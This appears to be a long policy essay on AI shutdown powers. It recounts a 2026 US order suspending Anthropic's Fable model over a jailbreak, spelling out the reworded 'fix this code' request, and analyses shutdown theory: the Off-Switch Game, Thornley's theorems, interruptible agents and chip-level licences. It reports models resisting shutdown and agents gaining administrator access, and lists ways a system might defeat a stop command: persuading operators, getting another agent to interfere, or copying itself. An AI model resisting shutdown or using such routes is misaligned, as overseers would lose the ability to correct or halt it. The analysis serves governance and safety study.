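Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos had fewer, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

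On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

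The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The order formally restricted only foreigners. But when Dario Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Anthropic could not keep the model available under those terms, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

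The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls, but only for Mythos (Mayer Brown, 2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days by Spencer Fane's count (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day.

### Was there a danger?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's account, in which a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic said the government already knew of those flaws and that other public models could find them too. It added that regulators would stop nearly all new releases if they applied the same standard to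 everyone.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and described the experiment. The researchers gave the models software containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when the researchers wrote "fix this code" instead. They then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic later ran its own comparison. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw.

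This is good evidence that the experiment gave attackers nothing new, but the same trick might still unlock something worse. Mowshowitz thinks the order was absurd, but he acknowledges the opposing argument that if a bear leaves its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry that it got out. To settle the matter, he suggests taking real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and testing whether someone using the trick on Fable can exploit it too.

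A US official said the government ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). But the order gave Anthropic no specific findings. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre have since examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view, the order is hard to justify on technical grounds.

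Fable returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.

### What the missing statute cost

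The improvised procedure took about a day from Amazon's call to the shutdown, and few legislatures could design a quicker one. But export controls are a poor tool for stopping a dangerous system. A company that could check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and its American employees could have kept running the model whatever it was doing. The order also took Mythos away from the people using it to find and repair weaknesses.

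The legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, considers the legal framework plausible. It applies most clearly to the model's weights, which are the technology itself, but people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. A rule covering only the weights would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have fixed the problem. Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, but Rozenshtein doubts that this would justify banning all foreign use unless the company's filters don't work.

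Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreigners everywhere. Its regulations treat cloud computing as a service outside export control. They also do not count giving a foreigner in the United States finished software as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. This weakens the argument Commerce could make that a foreign laboratory might copy Fable by training another model on its answers. The article's reading seems stronger. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law plainly covered it already.

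The order applied "until further notice" and set no test for lifting it. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme for new models. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, according to Perez. One person familiar with the June order called it a "de-facto licensing regime".

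Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must set standards and a process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not done this, and that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when using it is justified. The criticism is too harsh on the first point, because the AI Kill Switch Act names an official to give the order. It is fair on the other two, because the bill does not define "shut down" and, although it lists the incidents that would permit an order, it describes some of them very broadly.

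### Who could hold the power?

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, if staff are willing | Usually the best | To owners and customers, and to the public only where a law provides for it | Loses money by stopping |
| Minister or agency | Hours | Relies on the developer and on government testers | To the legislature, the courts and voters | May favour or punish particular companies |
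| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full case | Limited to what the parties present | Public reasons and appeals | Usually small |
| Independent technical body | Days, if it already has access to the model | Strong on testing, weaker on social costs | Weak unless the law says who can overrule it | Experts may have worked for developers |
| Several jointly | As slow as the slowest whose consent is necessary | Combines their evidence | Each can blame the others | Each can check the others |

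A developer should always be free to stop its own system, and it is often the only one that can do so in time. But others should also have the power to order a shutdown. OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, and Anthropic kept Fable online on 12 June until it received a binding order. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but it was judging a dispute in which it could lose hundreds of millions of users.

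A developer may also understand its models less well as they become more capable. Perez quotes Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company accepts that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be good at obscuring evidence. Anthropic responds by requiring very high standards of evidence. Perez finds this inadequate, and with reason, since a strict standard is little help to someone reading evidence that the system has altered.

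Courts can act quickly. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, and it lasts for up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. But someone has to bring the case, and the judge will understand only as much about the model as the lawyers can explain that day. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly, and that if the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even then, backup generators might keep the machines running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how the decision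 would be carried out.

An independent technical body would understand the evidence better than a judge. But Perez notes that the European Union's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risky model, cannot compel a developer to give it access or make anyone act on its findings. Similarly, in American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. This division lets investigators say what they think without weighing the cost to airlines, though the FAA may ignore them.

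Sharing the power to order a shutdown changes how often officials miss real emergencies and how often they act on false alarms. Suppose an agency and a technical body each recognise 90 per cent of real emergencies and mistake 10 per cent of false alarms for real ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, they will order a shutdown in 81 per cent of real emergencies and 1 per cent of false alarms. If either can act alone, they will order one in 99 per cent of real emergencies and 19 per cent of false alarms. Their mistakes will be less independent if both rely on the developer's test results. A law could combine the two rules by letting either body order a shutdown for a few days and requiring both to agree to extend it.

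### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

A trigger is the event or evidence that permits or requires a shutdown. The facts are easier to establish after people have been hurt. Acting on an earlier warning can prevent the harm but risks stopping a safe system. The definition of a kill switch in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) has this problem because it refers to shutting down processes "believed to be contributing" to harm.

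The law often leaves the company to judge whether a system is dangerous, which Perez calls a self-judging trigger. For instance, a bank that has to decide under the EU AI Act whether to suspend a risky system relies on the supplier's instructions and has no independent way to find the risks. In Perez's survey, only Korea and Vietnam have powers to respond to danger that don't depend on the company's judgement or on a breach of the rules. Korea can act on imminent harm, and Vietnam has a temporary power over older systems.

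The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the harm that stopping too late can do. After the first, the aviation agency's analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash killed 157 people less than five months later. If Anthropic's account is right, Fable is an example of the opposite mistake, a wrongful shutdown. Officials will probably fear that mistake more in ordinary times, because it angers millions of users the same evening, whereas an official who ignores a warning will usually face no consequences.

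A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the two risks compare. Suppose a model is worth $50 million a day to the people who use it, and testers need three days to find out whether a warning is correct. If the warning is correct and nobody acts, an attack will do $20 billion of damage. Halting the model for three days costs $150 million and prevents the attack. Blocking only requests related to hacking costs $15 million over the same period but prevents only half the damage. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the measure plus the probability that the warning is correct multiplied by the damage the attack would still do.

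| Chance that the warning is correct | Leave the model running | Block hacking requests | Halt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $25 million | $150 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $115 million | $150 million |
| 2% | $400 million | $215 million | $150 million |

The cheapest choice is to do nothing when the risk is 0.1 per cent, to block some requests at 1 per cent and to halt the model at 2 per cent. A full halt becomes the best option at about 1.35 per cent. If testing took 18 days instead of three, the halt would cost $900 million and the partial block $90 million, so a halt would become the best option only at 8.1 per cent. Officials who can test a model quickly can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence.

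The calculation stops being useful when someone claims that a system could kill everyone, because the possible damage is so large that almost any probability above zero would justify a halt. An official could use that argument against any model at any time. A law therefore also needs a minimum standard of evidence, such as a test result that a second team has reproduced, but the standard can't require proof of the catastrophe itself.

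### Political abuse and harm to users

Officials could use a shutdown power against a company they dislike. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes a clash of personalities and quotes someone saying that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor". An official gave a neutral reason for singling out the company, saying that no other model had reached Mythos's level. None of this proves that the motive was political, but without published criteria, outsiders could not tell a security decision from a grudge, and an honest official could not have shown that the decision was about security.

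The dispute also harmed users. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the harm, but organisations using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems lost time they had hoped to have before attackers obtained similar tools. Britain, a US ally, asked for an exemption and the US government refused, so British security researchers lost access through a decision that British voters could not influence. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

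Alex Stamos, a security expert who organised a letter of protest, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and setting up open-weight models. Companies that do this are better protected against any future shutdown, so an unnecessary order can make a later, necessary one less effective.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises a more drastic objection. Its prediction could come true if, for example, an attacker gained control of the switch and turned off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on. That risk is a reason to protect the switch well and require fallbacks, but a weak reason to have no switch, because a developer can already cut off its customers, and an attacker who took over the developer's systems could do the same.

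### Constitutional objections

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking property without due process, which normally means notice, reasons and a chance to reply. Emergencies are a recognised exception. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that its inspectors considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A shutdown law could probably also allow a shutdown before a hearing, if the hearing followed quickly.

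A quick hearing was unlikely in June because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that other federal agencies' decisions face. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but he doubted that one would, and he thought a lawsuit would end any chance of a negotiated settlement. Anthropic negotiated, but another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

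Shutdown orders may also conflict with free speech law. American courts protect the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, and they are especially suspicious of orders that block speech in advance. The law is unsettled on whether a model's answers count as protected speech. Legion Legaltech argued that Fable's output is "informational material", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. The government would have a much stronger case for stopping an agent that is breaking into computers than for silencing a model because of what it tells people. An order that shuts off all of a model's answers because a few are dangerous is also easier to challenge as too broad.

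Americans had a similar argument about the internet in 2010. Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a bill that would have given the president emergency powers over critical networks, and journalists called it the "kill switch bill". The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked how officials would decide which networks were critical and how they would protect free speech. They also objected that the president could renew the powers beyond 30 days. The sponsors replied that a 1934 law already gave the president broader powers over communications, and that their bill would narrow them. The bill expired without a vote. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off the internet during mass protests. The senators' next version, which also failed, expressly denied the president any power to shut the internet down.

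Turning off one AI model does much less damage to public debate than turning off the internet, because people can switch to another model or write for themselves. The difference would shrink if an order covered the few families of models that most AI products depend on. The sponsors' point about the 1934 law also applies to AI. Even if lawmakers reject a kill-switch bill, the government can still act, as Anthropic learned in June, by using older powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, often with weaker limits.

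### Limits on the power

Published criteria would be the best way to tell a real emergency from a pretext. Anthropic is drafting some for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by the published accounts, Amazon's technique would score low on the first three and high on the last, since anyone can type "fix this code". The criteria are sensible, but a regulator should adopt its own version, because the companies would otherwise be grading the flaws in their own products.

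Perez proposes an emergency power aimed at infrastructure. The agency that oversees AI could order cloud providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools to interrupt a specified activity when this is necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users
- state the agency's reasons
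- expire after a short period unless the agency shows afresh that it is necessary
- set the conditions for restarting and say who may certify that the company has met them

Those affected could obtain prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, reaches only the company that operates the system.

Perez's version is better suited to agents, whose developer may be unable or unwilling to stop them. But a cloud provider that receives an order has little reason to contest it, because its customer suffers most of the loss. The developer and the deployer must therefore be able to challenge an order addressed to someone else, and the agency must tell them about the order as soon as it safely can.

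With these limits, the June case might have gone as follows. The deadlines are only illustrative.

1. On Friday the agency receives Amazon's report, compares it with the published criteria and orders Anthropic to block the technique for 72 hours. If Anthropic can't do so that day, the agency suspends Fable but leaves Mythos with its vetted users.
2. The same evening, Anthropic's security staff receive the full report in confidence.
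3. Over the weekend an independent technical body repeats the experiment on Fable and on older models.
4. On Monday the order lapses unless the technical body supports an extension and a judge approves it. The agency publishes its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

If Anthropic's later findings are right, the testers would have seen over the weekend that much weaker models could do the same thing, and Fable would have been back online after three days instead of 18. If Sacks was right, they would have had solid evidence for keeping it offline.

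The terms of restarting need as much attention as the order itself, because a company losing money every day is in a weak position to refuse them. Some of Anthropic's promises in June, such as computing power for government research, had little to do with the flaw Amazon reported. Anthropic says the promises combined existing work with its own new proposals, and no published account shows that officials demanded them. But a future agency might demand such things, or ask for changes to a model's political answers. The law should limit the conditions for restarting to removing the danger named in the order, and let someone other than the agency that issued the order certify that the company has met them.

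## Would a superintelligent system let itself be shut down?

A power to stop an AI system works only if the system stops when it receives the command. There is little reason to doubt that ordinary software will. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that has no information about its own off switch and no way to reach it, so whether it stops depends only on its operators. An agent that can use computers, and whose training covered how computers and companies work, might be able to interfere, so whether it stops could also depend on its goals.

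### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

One argument holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, even if the system has no fear of death and no instruction to survive. A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has this reason because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call survival "instrumentally convergent", meaning that it helps achieve many different goals.

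In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two gaps in this argument. First, a system can have several goals at once, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Resisting shutdown would help with the coffee but conflict with that goal, and nobody can predict what the system would do without knowing how much weight it gives to each. Second, the argument has to cover cases in which continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Since a catastrophe would ruin most ordinary goals too, a system would resist shutdown in those cases only if it cared very little about people or had some other goal that outweighed the disaster.

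These are good objections to the claim that almost any capable system would fight its operators. They are less reassuring when the system and its operators disagree about the facts. In an emergency, people might believe that a system is about to do great harm while the system's calculations indicate that its plan is safe. It could then resist shutdown even if it gave human welfare a lot of weight.

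### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce that disagreement to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. Its only aim is to do what is best for that person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the person either allow the action or switch it off.

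Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always allows the good action and stops the harmful one, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though it calculates a 90% chance that its plan is good.

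But people make mistakes. If the overseer decides wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 9(1 − p) − 2p, or 9 − 11p. This is more than 7 only if p is below 2/11, or about 0.18. A robot that expects its overseer to be wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time will calculate that it does better by bypassing the overseer.

The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the probability that the action is harmful changes.

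| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Waiting is better while the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect overseer's approval, and loses an expected 10p by waiting for an overseer who wrongly blocks it with probability p. This is the most worrying result for superintelligence, because a system that knows far more than its overseers may be very sure of its plans and may correctly expect the overseers to make more mistakes than it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligent system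 might judge every adult to be similarly unfit to switch it off.

In this example, stopping good actions accounts for 9p of the 11p lost to human error. If a system reasons this way, officials who halt harmless systems too readily would therefore do more to weaken its incentive to defer than officials who sometimes miss a harmful one.

The incentive to wait also disappears if the robot treats a shutdown as a random event instead of as evidence about its plan. Random shutdowns half the time would only cut the plan's expected value from 7 to 3.5. The person at the switch is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

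Designers can't solve this by making a system as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and is too inefficient to be useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the person and the AI each know things the other does not, and finds that giving either one more information can make the AI wait more or less. Better reporting to overseers is still worthwhile, but legislators should not assume that it makes a system more willing to accept the overseers' decisions.

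### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley, also a philosopher, asks for a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems show why it is hard to meet all these conditions at once. He uses words such as "prefer" to describe patterns in a system's choices, whether or not it has feelings.

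According to the first theorem, a system will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what happens afterwards. The proof assumes that the system has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and favours actions that make the outcomes it prefers more likely. It also assumes that the system gives up nothing by interfering with the button and has no objection to interfering as such.

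The second theorem suggests that a useful system will usually have such a preference. Suppose a research system can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the system always either ranks two outcomes or counts them as exactly equal, it can be neutral between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence when somebody shuts it down.

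The third theorem drops the assumption that the system loses nothing by interfering with the shutdown button. A useful system must be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. Suppose the research system would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101. The more patient the system, the more it will give up to control the button, so developers can't rely on this loss to deter it.

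Thornley doubts that training a system not to interfere with its shutdown button can give real assurance. Developers can penalise the system for physically blocking the button, but it might learn to avoid only that method and still talk its operators out of pressing the button, get another agent to interfere, or build a copy that does not respond to the button. A trained aversion to interfering could also be too weak, holding during training but giving way when the system later finds an unusually large opportunity.

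Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes how much it shows about catastrophes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down gives a system new information, because people rarely make one without a reason. A system that cares about human wishes may also prefer obeying a request to ignoring it, in which case the first theorem would not apply to it. Thornley argues that it is hard to create systems that always do what people want, but as Thorstad says, this falls far short of showing that a system would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster.

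The theorems therefore show only that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown under certain conditions, and nobody knows how to check whether a particular neural network meets them. Thorstad's answer is also incomplete, because a request to stop changes a system's plans only if the system thinks the people making it might know something it doesn't, or if it gives enough weight to obeying them even when they are wrong. The Off-Switch Game shows how quickly the first reason weakens as a system becomes more confident. The second would have to come from training, so Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply to it.

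Researchers have tried to avoid the theorems' conclusions by changing what a system prefers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and concludes that a safe system needs to be uncertain and unable to rank some pairs of outcomes. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In a small grid world where agents collect coins, an agent trained this way does not consistently choose a longer run, even when it would collect more coins by doing so.

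Thorstad calls this lost performance a "safety tax" and shows that it can grow without limit as the extra time becomes more valuable. The loss would matter commercially, since customers want agents that keep a long project going. If the danger is real, the loss may still be worth accepting for the most powerful systems, but a developer that accepts it voluntarily could lose business to one that doesn't. That is an argument for a legal requirement, once researchers have a method that works outside grid worlds.

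### Learning as if interruptions never happened

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that learns by trial and reward. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If half of its trips earn nothing, the average reward for a trip is only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where it isn't shut down, even though the operator only meant to keep it dry.

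Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning methods avoid this bias. Q-learning, one of these methods, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the robot will make the best choice at the next step, whatever the operator actually forces it to do. Over time, it learns to act as if there will be no more interruptions. Another method, Sarsa, acquires the bias because it learns from the actions the robot takes, including the forced ones, but a small change to the method removes it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and they offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

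The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The designers must have given the system the right reward, and much of the worry about superintelligence is that they won't. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the environment must be finite and the system must be able to get from any situation to any other. Early in training, some attempted interruptions must randomly fail so that the system can keep exploring, and the guarantees hold only after the system has been learning for a very long time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can have these guarantees. They mention policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and include the methods developers commonly use to train language models with rewards.

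A system that ignores interruptions may also fail to prepare for them. If operators shut it down at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to save its work and leave nothing half finished, so it must expect the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled shutdowns may need a completely different solution.

### What the law can require

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is self-preservation or unclear instructions. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven recent models obeyed most requests to stop, but none obeyed every request. When models didn't stop, their explanations included unfinished work and doubts about whether the request was genuine.

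A system might fail to shut down because it is confused about the command or because it is protecting its goals. The system keeps running either way, so the cause hardly matters to an operator in an emergency, but it is very important for prevention. Clearer commands and a reliable way to verify them may be enough for a confused system, but a system that is protecting its goals would understand a clear command and still have a reason to resist it.

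A company could easily meet a legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability by installing a stop command, showing an inspector that it works and filing the result. If the system had no reason to resist during the test, or could tell a drill from a real shutdown, the test would provide little evidence that the command would work when needed. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown after a system had sabotaged a lawful instruction to stop, but the order would go to the company that had just failed to stop it.

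Legislators could strengthen the shutdown duty by requiring a stop mechanism that works without the system's cooperation. An inspector can check whether any account the agent uses can reach the mechanism, and whether its operators can act without the agent's help, without knowing the agent's goals. This requirement would be a reasonable minimum after the July 2026 incident, in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

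Several of the halting points described earlier, such as withdrawing passwords or cutting the power, meet this standard, and limits built into chips might too. But all these measures work only on equipment that the operators can identify and reach, so they would miss a copy running elsewhere. They also need people willing to use them, and the methods Thornley lists include persuasion, promises and threats. A superintelligent system might find it easier to convince an operator that the alarm is false than to disable a circuit breaker.

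The risk that a system will resist shutdown is the best argument for setting limits before deployment. A system that never receives access to payment accounts or the open internet has fewer ways to resist, whatever its goals are. Licences could impose such limits, but the limits make the system less useful, and a developer will be under pressure to loosen them once the system has behaved well for a few months.

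In a review of about 130 sources, Perez found that engineers had made real progress on resistance to shutdown but had no robust solution, and that the law was even further behind. The fallback services he proposes would help a bank or a hospital whose agent had failed, but would be of little use against a system that could defeat every attempt to contain it.

### Would legal rights make conflict less likely?

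A very different proposal would reduce a system's reasons to resist. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the danger that AI systems at or above human level will pursue goals people don't share. They want the law to let such systems make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for harm done to them.

They compare the default situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. In an example with invented figures, humans and an AI system each get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so humans try to switch the system off and the system tries to stop them.

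In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), Salib and Goldstein explain why two simpler laws would not help. Threatening to punish the system adds no deterrence if it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right to stay on would not be a credible promise, because people could break it whenever they became afraid, and the right benefits one side only at the other's expense. Contracts can benefit both sides, so people might trade computing power for a cure for a disease and then keep making bargains. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from taking it by threats.

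If continuing trade is worth another 4 to each side, but only while both remain peaceful, it raises the value of peace from 3 to 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Courts could also use fines to deter a system that owned property. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could then forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own intelligence.

Trade does not remove the danger entirely, even in this example. A side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful, so mutual fear could lead to conflict. Salib and Goldstein also concede that the incentives fail if people no longer have anything worth trading. They think this could take a long time, because even a system that is better at everything might leave less valuable work to people to focus on more valuable work. But that does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that trading with them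 would be worth more than taking their land and electricity.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar bargain and considers the objection that a superintelligence might keep to it only while still weak. It replies that AI systems would also want the agreement for protection against one another. That is plausible if there are many systems of similar strength, but that need would not restrain a system much stronger than all the others. Systems that needed protection from one another could also make an agreement that left people out.

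Some experts also worry that AI rights would make an off switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already balance conflicting rights, and a system with rights could receive a fair procedure and still be shut down. This seems right as law, since people have a right to liberty and the police can still arrest them. But a system that expected the hearing to go against it would have the same reason to resist as a system without rights. The conflict is sharper in *Against Coercion*, which would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing resources it needs to exist. A court could hardly order the destruction of those weights, which the British bill on superintelligence would normally require after a conviction.

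A more immediate problem, according to Chesterman (2026) in *From Slaves to Synths?*, is that making robots legal persons could leave the people they injure without compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman adds that software can already make contracts for its users without being a legal person. He thinks most legal systems could grant AI legal personality but that all of them should refrain for now.

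Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly meets this objection, because the AI systems would own property that a court could seize. The developer would also have to remain liable; otherwise it could move its riskiest work into a system with little money. Deciding when to grant these rights is harder. If lawmakers wait until a system is powerful enough to need persuading, it may have little reason to trust an offer made out of fear. If they act early and Thorstad is right about shutdown, they will have given property and the right to sue to software that never had a reason to resist, and the company that controls the software will probably use both.

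## Can shutdown and licensing be built into AI chips?

Most ways of halting an AI system depend on an operator who is willing and able to use them. Some engineers want to build a shutdown control into the chips instead, so that a chip stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. No AI chip on sale is known to need a regulator's permission to run. The American chip bill closest to passing deals with where chips are, not whether they may run.

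### Why regulators are interested in chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training sites use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. Chip production is also concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made the more advanced processors, and three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated the most advanced manufacturing. A rule that binds a few designers and manufacturers would therefore reach nearly every new frontier chip.

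Export controls already rely on this concentration, but they apply mainly when a chip is sold. Afterwards the buyer can resell the chip or smuggle it across a border. A chip operating licence would extend the authority's control to the chip's whole working life.

### How a chip operating licence works

The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip cannot do without, such as a switch that routes data. A licence would work as follows:

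1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. Each block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes these numbers to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for each number, and the owner returns the licences to the chip.
4. Each block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one, so an owner who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy.
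5. A valid licence raises the block's allowance, and every operation lowers it by one.
6. At zero the block halts its logic until a new licence arrives. The owner can't reuse the old licence, because the next one must match a new random number.

An expired licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes an "offline licensing" scheme from RAND, a policy research organisation, in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 130-day training run in the earlier example would take about 36 years, but the owner could still save work in progress.

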